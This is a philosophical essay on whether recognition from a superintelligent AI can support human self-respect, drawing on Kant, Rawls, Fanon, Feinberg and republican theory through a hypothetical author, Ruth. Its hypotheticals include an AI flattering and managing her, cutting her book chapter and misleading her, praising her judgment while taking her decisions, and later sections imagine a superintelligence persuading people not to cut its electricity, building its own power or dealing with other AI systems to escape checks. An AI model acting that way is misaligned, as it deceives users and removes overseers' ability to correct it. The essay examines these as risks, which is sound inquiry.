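According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant derives a duty to respect ourselves from our dignity as rational beings, and this duty rules out servility as well as lying and drunkenness. He thought that without duties to respect ourselves we could have no moral duties at all. He also describes a kind of self-respect that people earn, which combines noble pride in having acted well with humility about falling short of the moral law. Here too Ruth measures herself against the law and doesn't need to impress anyone else.

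This is convincing as an account of what *justifies* self-respect, but less so as psychology. Ruth is entitled to believe that her claims count even if nobody agrees with her. Kant held that we are always aware of our dignity, but the encyclopedia also describes what the philosopher Robin Dillon calls basal self-respect, an underlying sense of mattering that people need before the thought that they have dignity can help them. When it is secure, it can protect someone against failure and insult. In people who grow up in a society that devalues "their kind", it may be damaged, and they then misjudge the evidence about their own worth. Such a person might accept Kant's whole argument and still not feel that it applied to them.

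Someone's steady regard might help her where the argument doesn't. It would then help cause her self-respect without justifying it, just as reading glasses help a tenant read her lease without changing its terms.

### Hill on servility

In *Servility and self-respect*, the Kantian philosopher Thomas Hill (1991) examines what is missing when someone lacks self-respect, and asks why servility seems to be a vice even when the servile person sacrifices only her own interests. In his best-known example, a wife devotes herself entirely to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers and willingly moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. Another example is a man who thinks so little of himself that he lets others take advantage of him.

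In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) says the fault he saw in such people was that they either don't know they have the same basic rights as everyone else, or know it and care too little about those rights. Nobody has to earn basic respect, so they have misjudged their rights, whatever they think of their talents.

This is why praise may do little for self-respect. Suppose the system tells the self-deprecating man, truthfully, that he is a gifted carpenter. He starts sending proper bills and stops apologizing to his customers. But he still mistakenly believes that he has to earn his basic rights, and now thinks he has earned them. If he loses his skill, he will go back to apologizing, and until then he may expect worse carpenters to apologize to him.

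The system could instead tell him directly that he is entitled to be paid. This is more useful, and lawyers and union representatives do the same for people. But he might then believe it only because the system said so. Suppose the deferential wife's husband tells her that she is his equal, and she agrees because he is usually right about such things. Her belief is true, but she holds it on his authority and would drop it if he changed his mind.

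The trap is worse with a superintelligence, since Ruth would have much better reasons to defer to it than the wife has to defer to her husband. She would be sensible to trust its advice about pneumonia. If she also takes its word that her claims count, one test of her self-respect is whether she could press a claim against the system itself, for instance by insisting that it restore the chapter it dropped from her book. She needn't pass this test at first. Children usually come to believe that they matter from how their parents treat them, and they understand the reasons later.

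Hill came to think that his account didn't cover every case. A person can know her rights and still not respect herself, because she thinks she has done nothing to be proud of. True praise of her character could help her, since she doubts her merit.

### Can a superior be an associate?

The political philosopher John Rawls gave other people's approval a much larger role in self-respect than Kant did. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defines self-respect as the conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to do it. He thinks two things support the conviction: a plan that makes interesting use of the person's abilities, and appreciation for what she does from people whom she esteems and whose company she enjoys. He says it is "impossible" for her to keep believing that what she does is worthwhile unless her associates appreciate it.

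That is probably a little too strong, though even van Gogh, who sold very few paintings, had a brother who believed in them. Rawls also uses "self-respect" and "self-esteem" interchangeably. According to Stark's *Rawlsian Self-Respect*, most writers on the subject think his argument confuses two ideals. Ruth's belief that the canal book was worth six years of her life is closer to what we have called self-esteem. Her sense that her claims count depends more on the other support Rawls mentions, citizens' respect for one another's ends in public life.

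A superior can still be an associate in Rawls's sense. A professional cellist who plays quartets with three amateurs every Thursday is their associate because she shares the activity and enjoys it, while a famous critic who hears them once and writes a fair review is not. Rawls says that others tend to value what we do only if they admire it or take pleasure in it. The system might judge Ruth's book good without doing either, just as an examiner can give top marks to an essay that bored him. It would then be a good judge of her work but not her associate.

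Rawls adds that the group must suit the abilities and wants of its members, and that "the absolute level of achievement" is irrelevant. The dozen members of a canal society can therefore support Ruth's confidence even if a superintelligence could write a better history in a minute. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence's great advantage, its ability to tell exactly how good her book is, hardly matters for this kind of support.

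He similarly says that people tend to feel ashamed of falling short in what they have set out to do, so someone with no musical ability who never tried to be a musician feels no shame about it. Ruth never set out to write better than every possible author. She would lose more if the members of the society took their drafts to the system and stopped reading one another's. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people who used a flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but felt no better understood by other humans than people who used a neutral one.

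### The child's sixpence

Esteem, in Honneth's sense, is partly for what people contribute, and it is hard to contribute anything to someone who needs nothing. In *On God*, a passage from *Mere Christianity*, Lewis imagines a small child who asks his father for sixpence to buy the father a birthday present. The father hands over the money and is pleased with the present, but Lewis says "only an idiot" would think he had made a profit. Lewis argues that people likewise can't give God anything that isn't already his, because he gave them every ability they have.

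Ruth is better placed than the child, since her memory and stubbornness didn't come from the system. But if the system had found the documents for her, rewritten the weak chapters and then praised the book, she might reasonably wonder whose work it was praising. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), a study of people's own creative work, found that people felt less connected to work they had done with AI than to work they had done without it, and considered it less authentic and less creative. People may use AI more for projects they care less about, which could explain part of the difference.

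Even if she wrote every word herself, the system still doesn't need the book, but it could esteem her effort. Lewis borrows a remark from the Scottish writer George MacDonald that any father is pleased by a baby's first attempt to walk, but no father would be satisfied with less than a firm walk from a grown-up son. MacDonald said that God is "easy to please, but hard to satisfy". So a superior can be sincerely pleased by something far below its own standards.

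But a baby's first steps please her father partly because she will walk properly one day, and Ruth isn't going to grow into a superintelligence. Corpus and Good (2020) review research on praise and warn that people, especially adolescents, may take praise for effort as a sign of low ability. In one experiment in *You did incredibly well!* (2023), children judged that a pupil who got inflated praise was more hardworking but less smart. People can tell from praise what the praiser expected, so if the system marvels at Ruth's spelling, she learns that it expected very little of her.

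Effort also has to go into something worth doing. If Ruth had spent six years counting the bricks in the lock walls, the system could admire her patience but not much else. Effort is therefore only a partial answer to the problem, because it can show something good about her character, such as her honesty with difficult archives, but not that she contributed anything.

Value to other humans is a better answer. If the child had spent the sixpence on a present for his sister, she would have gained something, and the father could have admired him for it. Ruth's book has value to the town because people whose families worked on the boats can find their grandparents in it. The system can esteem her for this without needing the book, just as a doctor can admire how a nurse looks after someone else's patients.

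But the system could also give the town a better canal history overnight. This reduces the value of some of Ruth's work, such as her tables of coal tonnage, and the system would be flattering her if it denied this. The system's greater ability matters less where people want the contribution to come from a particular person. Some readers will want a history by the woman who drove their bus, and people visit friends in hospital even when someone else could cheer them up more efficiently. So the answer works for things that people want from one another, but much less well for things they want only for the result.

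Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that if a sentient superintelligence couldn't fully reproduce human bodily experience, it would "covet and value" our ability to fall in love, cry or enjoy a meal. This is a guess, and even if it is right, nearly everybody has these abilities, so Ruth couldn't take such esteem as a sign that she had done anything well. The system might also value her only as a curiosity.

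### Praise that could have gone the other way

In *The Politics of Recognition*, Taylor considers the demand that universities judge the works of neglected cultures equal in worth to the European canon. He thinks it makes sense to ask scholars to start from the presumption that another culture has something important to say, but that demanding a favorable conclusion makes no more sense than demanding that they find the earth flat. A scholar who gives one because people insisted on it is only pretending to respect them. Taylor calls this "breathtaking condescension" and thinks it shows contempt for the intelligence of the people it is supposed to honor.

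The argument applies to manuscripts too. If Ruth lets the system see that she badly needs her book to be good, and it calls the book good because of that need, it is managing her. Its praise is then worth no more than that of Lear's elder daughters, because it would have praised the book even if it were bad.

A kind system would find it hardest to give Ruth an unfavorable verdict when she was feeling low. Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman (2016), in *Praise Paradox*, report that adults tend to give inflated praise to the children with the least self-esteem. When those children then struggle or fail, the praise can lower their self-worth, which may prompt adults to inflate their praise further. Honest criticism can be more respectful. Hill, in *Respect for Humanity*, observes that even furious argument leaves people some room to start talking again, whereas cold, silent contempt does not. If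 the system tells Ruth she has misread a ledger, she can check the ledger and argue back.

Taylor also thinks that a real judgment takes study, which may change the judge's standards. Someone who listens to an Indian raga for the qualities of Bach's keyboard music will miss its point. A hasty favorable verdict would "praise the other for being like us". The system would make this mistake if it admired Ruth's book for resembling the one it would have written. It would have to be willing to learn from her what merits a local history by a retired bus driver can have.

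The praiser also has to care about the thing it praises. Telech (2024) argues in *Standing to Praise* that praise can be out of place even when it is true and the praiser has good evidence for it. In Telech's example, Basil tells his brother Andrei that his hard work is going to help people. This is true, but Andrei can reasonably be put off, because Basil's omissions have shown that he isn't committed to helping people. The system would be in Basil's position if it praised Ruth's honesty while misleading her about what it had done to her chapters.

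Well-meant praise can demean someone. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2026), the philosopher Jules Holroyd describes noticing patterns of everyday praise that seemed to rest on stereotypes. A stranger who congratulates a father for taking his children to the park may be sincere but still reveals low expectations of fathers.

All this applies to esteem, but respect works differently because Ruth can demand it. McBride argues in *Demanding Recognition* that we should separate demands for equal respect, which are compatible with liberal equality, from demands for esteem on behalf of particular groups, which are not. Someone has to read Ruth's book before judging whether it is good, but no similar assessment should be needed to establish that her claims count. If the system announced that it had investigated and concluded that they did, she could reasonably feel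 insulted, even though the conclusion was in her favor. It would show its respect for her through what it did when she made a claim.

### Self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem

Honneth traces self-confidence, a basic trust in oneself, to love. Praise is a poor substitute because it depends on performance, but patient attention might help more. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of AI companions, had become more confident and wanted company more, but couldn't say whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through some problems. So a system's regard can probably help someone who lacks this trust, though it would be worrying if their confidence disappeared whenever the system was offline. It is hard to see why the system's superiority would matter here, since a child can gain this trust from a grandmother who isn't brilliant.

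A superior's approval can't justify self-respect, and praise for talent may not correct a servile person's mistake about their rights. The system could still help Ruth by explaining her rights or by consistently treating her as someone who has them. If it accepts her "no" as final on matters that are hers to decide, she gets some practice in making claims. But she would have to be able to keep her self-respect if the system disagreed with her, and its intelligence makes that harder.

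A superior's approval can do the most for self-esteem. If Ruth knows that the system has read her book carefully and would have told her if it was bad, she has better grounds for pride in the book than most authors have had. But the system might honestly think less of her next one. It can also assure her that she got the canal right, but she may still care more about whether anyone in the town reads the book.

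## Is recognition worth less when it is granted from above?

Ruth hasn't had to fight for anything the system has given her. It chose to praise her book and to tell her that she matters. Fanon (1952) argues that how people get their freedom matters a great deal, whereas most people would say that a right is just as much a right when someone grants it willingly. He makes this argument in *The Black Man and Hegel*, part of a chapter in *Black Skin, White Masks*, using the end of slavery in the French colonies as his example.

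### Freed without a struggle

In Fanon's account, slavery ended on French soil after an influential white man suggested to his friends that they be kind and the other masters grudgingly agreed. The slave did nothing to bring about his freedom. His way of life changed, but he did not go "from one life to another". He now lived by values he hadn't helped to make, and the liberty and justice he later fought for were "a white liberty and a white justice".

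France also wanted to be thanked. Fanon mentions the many statues in which a white figure of France strokes the hair of a docile black man who has just been freed from his chains. He also describes a mother who tells her son to thank the gentleman, while the son often dreams of shouting something scandalous instead.

Fanon thinks the freed man is left unsure whether white people see him as a free being like themselves. A white man calls him brother and tells him there is no difference between them, but he knows there is one. He would almost prefer an insult, because then he could fight back. Mostly he meets indifference or "paternalistic curiosity", so his uncertainty lasts, and he keeps watching for signs that they don't see him that way.

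Fanon connects this with a remark Hegel makes about the fight to the death. Hegel says that others may accept a man as a person even if he has never put his life at stake, but that such a man still lacks "the truth of this recognition". His freedom is still unproven, even if others call him free. Similarly, a soldier whose general gives him a medal for courage when he has never seen battle may well be brave, but neither of them has any evidence of it.

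### What struggle is supposed to add

Hogan (2018), in *Frantz Fanon's Engagement with Hegel's Master-Slave Dialectic*, reconstructs Fanon's argument, whose main premise is that only people who have struggled for recognition are worthy of it and know that they are. In this argument, Black people in France had political freedom without having fought for it, which made them less likely to struggle. Their freedom therefore made it harder for them to become worthy of recognition and to know that they were.

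The claim about worthiness is very hard to accept if it concerns moral status. A newborn has moral status without having struggled for anything, and enslaved people had a claim to freedom whether or not they rebelled. The claim about knowledge is more plausible, since people do learn what they care about and what they can do by taking risks.

Those risks needn't be mortal. Ng (2024), in *Fanon and Hegel on the Recognition of Humanity*, warns against taking the risk of life too literally. On this reading, what matters to both Hegel and Fanon is that people do things they can't take back and accept responsibility for them. Hegel's fighters learn that life is as essential to them as self-consciousness. As we saw, Hegel also thought that citizens of a state already have the recognition the fighters sought. *The “Recognition Trap”*, a draft paper on Fanon, suggests that struggle became necessary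 again for Fanon because the colonial state threatened people's freedom. If so, struggle is a remedy for bad institutions, and people with good ones might not need it.

### Reciprocity and a mistake about Martinique

Fanon says that Hegel's account rests on an "absolute reciprocity" that was missing in the colonies. Several commentators, including the philosopher Lewis Gordon, take him to mean that Hegel's two fighters see each other as human from the start, whereas white colonists did not see black people that way.

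In *Fanon, Hegel, and the Problem of Reciprocity*, Badenhorst (2022) argues that Fanon saw a lack of mutual *struggle*. Fanon contrasts black Frenchmen with black Americans, who fight and have to be fought. Racism shaped both countries, so it can't explain the contrast. On Ng's reading, Fanon wanted more than the thin reciprocity possible even between master and servant. He wanted neither side to subjugate the other, and he thought people have to struggle for this where a society systematically denies it.

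If Badenhorst is right, it wouldn't be enough for the system to come to see Ruth as a person. To gain what Fanon found missing, she would also have to do something herself.

But Badenhorst points out that Fanon got the history wrong. Enslaved people in Martinique rebelled repeatedly, and a final insurrection forced the governor to declare slavery abolished before the official decree arrived from France. Fanon's biographer David Macey attributes the error to French schooling, which presented France as a benefactor even to the descendants of the people it had enslaved.

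This error matters to Fanon's argument. If people in Martinique did fight for their freedom, the uncertainty he saw there a century later can't have come from the lack of a fight. It probably had more to do with their descendants having learned to think of freedom as a gift, and with many white people still treating them as inferiors.

Other cases also suggest that struggle is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army in the American Civil War, and many died. Yet by the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote away from most of their Black citizens. A Norwegian woman who turned eighteen last year never had to fight for her vote, and she doesn't worry about whether officials will count it. If they refused, she could go to court, and millions of people would be outraged on her behalf.

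As Fanon's defenders can point out, earlier generations of Norwegian women fought for the vote, and their fight helped build the institutions that protect a Norwegian woman today. But her security comes from those institutions, and she would be just as secure if parliament had set them up unprompted. Fanon is also right that struggle changes the people who take part in it, but the struggle need not be deadly. A bus driver who wins a grievance hearing against her employer learns that she can make a claim and have it upheld.

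### Recognition on the state's terms

Glen Coulthard, a political theorist from the Yellowknives Dene First Nation in northern Canada, applies Fanon's argument to a government that says it wants to recognize people. *Subjects of Empire* (Coulthard, 2007) is mainly a reply to Charles Taylor, who had recommended that Canada recognize Indigenous peoples as distinct communities and give them some self-government. Coulthard notices that Taylor describes recognition as something a dominant group "grants" or "accords". A dominant group that grants recognition also sets its terms, and Canada has recognized Indigenous rights only as far as they don't challenge its authority over the land.

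He cites *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, a 1997 case in which Canada's Supreme Court said that governments could infringe Aboriginal rights for "a compelling and substantial legislative objective". These objectives could include forestry, mining, hydroelectric power and the settlement of foreign populations. The government must justify the infringement, so the rights give some protection. But the state that wants to build a dam, for example, also recognizes the right and appoints the judges who rule on whether the dam is important enough to infringe it.

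Coulthard also worries that such recognition may change the people who receive it. Land claims use the language of property, so communities that spend years pursuing them may come to think of themselves as property owners, who can lose their land through sale or expropriation. Something similar could happen to Ruth. Suppose the system invites people to object to its decisions, but records every objection as a preference with a strength from one to ten. She rates her objection to losing the chapter about the drowning an eight. After a few years of this, she may come to think that she merely prefers the system not to cut chapters from her book, and forget that it had no right to cut them.

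Coulthard's remedy, which he takes from Fanon, is to turn away from the colonizer and find a sense of worth in one's own traditions and in common action. He doesn't follow Fanon in thinking that violence cleanses people, and he mentions the damage that Algeria's war of independence left behind. The remedy is psychologically realistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of resistance movements often draw strength from recognizing one another, which makes everyone else's disrespect matter less to them. But a community that no longer cares what the government thinks of it still needs the government not to build a dam that floods its valley.

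*The “Recognition Trap”* reads Fanon more modestly, as warning people not to mistake recognition for freedom. It treats turning away from recognition as temporary, because Fanon still hoped people would eventually recognize each other as equals.

### Recognition that keeps people in their place

Another worry is that recognition can make people obey. The French Marxist Louis Althusser thought this was its main function, since the state offers citizens a recognized place in society on condition that they behave. Honneth (2009) responds to such doubts in *Recognition as Ideology*, where his examples include the esteem that societies have given to good housewives and heroic soldiers. A woman whom everyone admires as a devoted mother may think well of herself and so be less likely to ask why she has no money of her own. The glory attached to soldiers helped ensure that enough men went willingly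 to war.

The recognition in these examples can be sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dutiful maid in the eighteenth century whose lord treats her decently by the standards of the time, which may include acting as if she were invisible. Some philosophers see some good even in the recognition she gets for being dutiful, because it strengthens her sense of worth and is much better than contempt. Others regret it because it weakens her will to resist, though it could easily have both effects.

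Honneth's test for separating ideological recognition from the genuine kind is, roughly, whether the recognition comes with the material changes that would make it true. An employer who starts calling his staff "entrepreneurs", but gives them less security and no more control over their work, fails the test.

The test is useful for a superintelligence too. The system might admire people for their good judgment whenever they leave a decision to it. Ruth might hand over decisions about her pension, then her garden and finally the second edition of her book, and each time it would sincerely tell her how sensible she was. If it praises her judgment but leaves her no decisions to make, its praise is ideological in Honneth's sense. In *Interview with Glen Coulthard*, Coulthard says that the Canadian state manages dissent through recognition and uses force when that fails. A superintelligence might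 manage dissent so well that it never needed force, and people would then have trouble noticing that it was managing them.

### Nowheresville

Even if a superior is sincere and has no wish to control anyone, people may lack something that kindness can't supply. Feinberg (1970) argues this in *The Nature and Value of Rights* by imagining Nowheresville, a place where people are at least as kind as in our world but nobody has rights.

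Feinberg builds the place up in steps, first adding duties that people don't owe *to* one another. Drivers stop at red lights because the law requires it, and when two of them collide, neither has a grievance against the other. He then adds rewards that people deserve. A master gives a good servant something extra because it seems fitting, and the servant is grateful. If the master forgets, the servant doesn't complain, because the extra was a favor. Finally, Feinberg adds promises and contracts, but everyone owes their performance to God or a sovereign instead of to the other party. He compares this to a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will happily apologize to his father but hates apologizing to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

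The people of Nowheresville can't make claims. They may ask for things, or take them by force or trickery, but it never occurs to them to demand something as their due. Feinberg thinks the ability to make claims lets people "look others in the eye". He suggests that respecting a person may simply be respecting her rights, and that human dignity may be no more than the recognizable capacity to assert claims.

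He also distinguishes claiming *that* something is so from making a claim *to* something. Anyone can claim that an umbrella is yours, but only you or your representative can claim the umbrella. The system could correctly announce that Ruth has a right to decide what goes into her book. But only Ruth, or someone acting for her, can demand the missing chapter back, and she can also decide to let the matter drop. If the system restores the chapter out of kindness before she can respond, she gets it back without having had a say in whether it was restored.

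Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a set of class notes, asks why the ability to criticize wouldn't be enough for self-respect. A servant in Nowheresville, Feinberg's imagined world without rights, could still tell his master that he had behaved badly. This is a good objection to Feinberg's view that self-respect requires rights, and Epictetus, who had been a slave, would have agreed. But a critic has no more control over the matter than any bystander, whereas a claimant can insist on what she is owed or release the other person from the duty. Feinberg is probably wrong that self-respect requires rights, but he is right that rights give people a way to exercise it.

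According to other Pomona College notes, lacking rights is more clearly a blow to self-respect if you think that others have them. A superintelligence could put people in this position. If it expected honesty from Ruth as its due but regarded its own honesty toward her as a kindness, only she would be in Nowheresville.

### The kind master

Suppose the system gives Ruth rights she can claim. If it can also cancel them whenever it likes, she still depends on its goodwill. The republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome, holds that this dependence alone makes her unfree.

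Republican philosophers think a slave is obviously unfree even if his master happens to let him do as he likes. On a common view of liberty, he would count as free because nobody interferes with him. Philip Pettit, who did most to revive the republican tradition, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it *can* interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Taxes needn't be arbitrary in a democracy, because people can contest them and vote the government out. Pettit's everyday test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

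Some philosophers conclude that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, as saying that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Republican philosophers reply that a pet's owner is still its master, however kind. It wouldn't be enough for the system to consult people and explain itself. Citizens can ultimately check a government because they can overthrow it, and a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to do that. People would also have a reason to flatter it in case its mood changed. On this view, making a superintelligence friendly wouldn't protect human freedom, so we should reconsider building one at all.

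One difficulty is that the mere ability to interfere seems to be everywhere. Denmark's army could presumably seize power, but it would be odd to call Danes the slaves of their army. A republican can answer that a coup would be difficult and risky, since soldiers might refuse and civilians would resist. Domination then depends on how hard it would be for the powerful party to get its way, and for a superintelligence it might not be hard at all.

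The argument is also about freedom, and it doesn't follow that a dominated person gets no recognition worth having. When John Stuart Mill was about to marry Harriet Taylor in 1851, English law gave a husband sweeping control over his wife's property and person. Mill wrote a formal protest against the law and promised never to use those powers. He plainly respected her, and his respect wasn't worthless just because the law made him her superior. But she lacked security, because no court would have held him to his promise if he had changed his mind.

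This suggests a better condition than Fanon's. People needn't have won their recognition in a fight, but they must be able to claim what it entitles them to, and whoever granted it must not be able to take it back at will. Parliaments can repeal almost any right, but not at will, because they have to do it in public and give reasons, and the people affected can organize against them.

### Could a superintelligence bind itself?

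A superintelligence that cared about people might accept all this and try to limit its own power. It could begin, as Mill did, with a promise. This would give people a real moral claim, which they could waive. But a promise restrains only someone who chooses to keep it or whom others can hold to it. Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign can't be bound by his own laws, because whoever can bind himself can also release himself. Mill couldn't legally give up his powers either, and it was Parliament that later gave married women control of their property.

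The system might instead change its own goals so that it could never want to withdraw people's rights. Strict republicans would say that people were still at its mercy, because it could harm them *if* it wanted to. This seems too demanding, since people aren't subject to the system's whims about something it can't want. The practical objections are more serious. People would need some way to check that the system had made the change, and any mistake in its idea of their interests would also become permanent.

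The superintelligence's remaining option is to give up power. It could leave people in control of something it needs, such as its electricity supply, or share authority with other AI systems that could stop it. This addresses the republican worry directly, but it is hard to do well. The superintelligence might later persuade people not to cut off its electricity, build its own power station or make a deal with the other systems.

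Magna Carta is a mixed precedent for recognition granted from above. King John accepted it in June 1215, including a clause that let twenty-five barons seize his castles if he broke it. By the end of August, the pope had annulled it at John's request. The charter survived largely because later kings reissued it when they needed money, as Henry III did in 1225 in return for a tax.

So self-binding is most credible while the superior still needs something. For a superintelligence, that would probably be early on, while it still depended on people to keep it running. But at that stage people could also impose limits on it themselves, so their rights wouldn't come only from above.

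### When the superiority is real

Colonized people were the equals of the rulers who called them primitive, though colonial schools and courts taught otherwise. A superintelligence, however, would be more capable than Ruth at nearly every intellectual task. This is the main difference between the cases, and it means that parts of the anticolonial argument don't apply to a superintelligence.

A colonized person who believed that he was naturally less intelligent than a Frenchman had accepted a lie. But if Ruth believes that the system could write a better canal history than she can, she is right, and she doesn't need to overcome that belief. It would be strange for the system to tell her, "There is no difference between us." The system would show her more respect by admitting the difference and still treating her claims as binding.

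The appeal to struggle is also weak. Teixeira, in *Master-Slave Dialectics (in the Colonies)*, observes that the fight produces the inequality in Hegel's story, whereas for Fanon the inequality comes first and the fight can end it. A fight could end colonial inequality because people had created it and could undo it. But no fight would make Ruth as intelligent as the system, and she could probably win one only if the system let her, so her victory would be another gift. If recognition had to be won from the recognizer by force, people already living under a superintelligence could never get it. Any struggle that mattered would have to happen earlier, with the companies and governments that decide what powers such a system gets.

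Other parts hold up better. Colonial rulers argued that the colonized were less able and therefore had no right to govern themselves. The premise was false, and even if it had been true, the conclusion wouldn't have followed. Thomas Jefferson, who owned hundreds of slaves, made this point in an 1809 letter about the abilities of Black people, when he wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding didn't make him lord of anyone else's person or property. Real ability does justify some deference, as with Ruth's pneumonia, but knowing about lungs doesn't entitle the system to decide whether she takes antibiotics.

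Coulthard's complaint about who sets the terms is therefore partly right. A wiser being might well write better rules than people would, and most of us live contentedly under constitutions we didn't write. But we can object to those constitutions and amend them, and people would need the same power over rules that came from a superintelligence.

Superior intelligence doesn't affect Feinberg's argument, since a creditor can be much less intelligent than her debtor and still demand her money, but it does strengthen the republican argument. Human masters fall ill, quarrel with one another and depend on overseers who may not obey, which is partly why enslaved people in Martinique could force a governor to act. People under a superintelligence might find no such weakness to use, so they would need to establish checks on it before it became that powerful.

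## Can an AI system recognize anyone, and how do people take its regard?

So far we have assumed that the system can recognize Ruth. To do so, it would have to take her to have a certain worth or authority, not just behave as though it did. A parking meter treats everyone equally without taking anyone to be an equal. If the system differs from the meter only in being much more complicated, it has imitated recognition very well but has not recognized Ruth.

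### What a recognizer has to be

Hegel describes recognition as a relation between self-conscious beings, which suggests that a recognizer must be conscious. In *Inside the Canny Valley*, Higgins (2021) argues for the stricter view that recognition belongs to a specifically human way of being, and that people would almost certainly exclude AI from it.

Higgins's argument draws on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Jean-Paul Sartre. A teacher acts as people expect teachers to act, and people can understand even a rebellious teacher only in relation to those expectations. When people recognize one another, they usually reinforce shared expectations, including those about what a human being is. Higgins concludes that individual humans and humanity define each other in a closed circle. A robot that looked, thought and behaved exactly like a human would still be outside the circle, because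 anyone who knew it was artificial would begin to question what it did. If it criticized a human prejudice, for example, people could attribute the criticism to its design.

A superintelligence would also be outside because people couldn't see its powers as possibilities for themselves. Higgins says that, for this reason, a telepath or someone who could naturally run a hundred meters in five seconds would be at the very edge of humanness.

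People may well react this way, but that wouldn't show that the robot couldn't recognize anyone. Higgins compares the reaction to racism and xenophobia, and a racist's refusal to accept another man's respect doesn't show that the man can't give it. If a telepath apologized to Ruth for reading her thoughts, it would be odd to say that she had received no recognition because he wasn't quite human. Higgins also expects the bias against artificial beings to fade eventually.

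Consciousness is a more serious requirement, though probably not for every form of recognition. It is hard to see how something that felt nothing could love Ruth, but it is less clear whether respect requires consciousness. A state can respect its citizens' rights without being conscious, although it acts through officials who are. If the system always accepted Ruth's "no" on matters that were hers to decide, even when it could have gained by ignoring her and nobody would have found out, it would be doing most of what respect requires. But if it wasn't conscious, she still wouldn't matter to it. That might make little difference to her when she was claiming her pension, but a great deal when she was low and wanted company.

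### Recognition without a conscious recognizer

Some philosophers of technology put less weight on what happens inside the machine. *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology* (Waelen, 2022) describes face-scanning systems that have led police to arrest the wrong person, labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas, or could only sort people into "male" and "female", leaving no place for anyone who is neither. These failures mostly affect the same groups, who get the message that they are less important members of society, and this can damage their self-respect and self-esteem. Waelen accepts that technology can't intentionally recognize anyone, but people can experience their relation to it as similar to their relations with other people, so it can harm them in similar ways.

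The harm is real, but we can explain it without treating the scanner as a recognizer. If a town hall has steps and no ramp, a wheelchair user may well feel like a second-class citizen. She would be right to blame the people who built it, but the steps haven't misrecognized her. Similarly, a system that treated everyone well might express its designers' respect, whether or not it respected anyone itself.

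Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, argues that recognition between humans and technology can go in either direction, but never both ways at once. As part of this argument, Juchniewicz discusses soldiers who risk their lives for bomb-disposal robots. Gertz explained their behavior as solidarity with a machine that had taken over a human job. Juchniewicz objects that a cash machine has taken over a bank clerk's job, yet hardly anyone would risk their life for one. The robots are vulnerable but hard to destroy, so destroying one takes violence. Juchniewicz thinks this combination moves people morally even if they know that a robot doesn't suffer as they do.

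This may explain why people care about machines. Juchniewicz argues that a machine can recognize a *person*, relying on Laitinen's idea of adequate regard, which doesn't require mutuality, and on Waelen's view that the technology's effect on the person's self-development is what matters. But an effect isn't enough for recognition, since Ruth might read in a horoscope that she has rare gifts and be cheered up for a week, although its writer had never heard of her.

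Laitinen's own standard is stricter because adequate regard has to respond to the person. The system recognizes Ruth only if it would have treated her differently had she been different in some relevant way, which is close to the sincerity condition. This may not require consciousness, but it does rule out horoscopes, which aren't written in response to the individual reader.

(Gertz has a more permissive view, which Juchniewicz also discusses. In Hegel's first encounter, he argues, the other only has to *appear* to be conscious. That may be enough to start the fight, but a fighter who discovered that he had beaten a puppet wouldn't think that anyone had confirmed his freedom.)

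The response also has to be fairly stable. In *Geist in the Machine*, Magee (2026) gave an AI tutor instructions based on Hegel, telling it to treat the learner as an autonomous subject. Its tutoring scores rose by 1.34 to 1.92 standard deviations, a very large improvement. But language models also played the learners and the judges, so the experiment shows that written instructions can produce recognition-like behavior, not that anyone was recognized. If a tutor respects its pupils only because of a line in its instructions, it may stop when someone deletes that line.

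### Is it undignified to treat a chatbot as a person?

Most worries about chatbots concern what they might do to us. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) worry about what we do to ourselves when we treat them as people. Their argument relies on Darwall's account of second-personal authority, and goes roughly like this:

1. Self-respect requires us to uphold our standing as members of the moral community, whose members can make claims on one another.
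2. When we make a claim on someone or accept a claim from them, we treat them as a member too.
3. If the other party is incapable of recognizing our authority in return, accepting its authority is a kind of submission.
4. Current chatbots can't respond to moral reasons or have moral attitudes, so they are incapable of this.
5. So we fail to respect ourselves when we treat current chatbots as fellow members.

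They illustrate the third step with Incitatus, the horse that the Roman emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. A horse in the senate might be funny, but senators would be humiliated if they had to consider its "opinions". Incitatus wouldn't fool anyone, but a chatbot could, because it produces all the usual signs of respect.

On this view, asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo is harmless because it is like pressing a button. Asking it to rearrange your week so that you get more work done without neglecting your family is not harmless, because someone has to judge what counts as neglect. Asking for life advice is worse, and treating a chatbot as a friend or lover is worst. Proponents accept that companion chatbots may relieve loneliness, but reply that putting your interests above your dignity is a standard example of lacking self-respect.

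The schedule example seems to confuse two kinds of authority. If I trust a barometer, I give its reading some weight, but I don't think it can demand anything of me. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan her week may be foolish to trust it about her family, but she hasn't submitted to it.

They have a better case about complaints. When a railway company cancels a passenger's train, she may want it to acknowledge that it let her down, as well as refund her ticket. A chatbot can arrange the refund and produce the words "I'm very sorry", but it isn't sorry. A sincere apology is missing, though the company seems to have shown the disrespect, by leaving it to software. The passenger has stood up for herself by complaining.

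The argument is strongest when people actually submit to a chatbot. If a man cancels dinner with his sister because his companion chatbot said it would be hurt, he has accepted a claim on his time that it had no standing to make. The argument is weaker for a lonely man who chats with it before bed, knowing roughly what it is, because he hasn't obviously done anything undignified.

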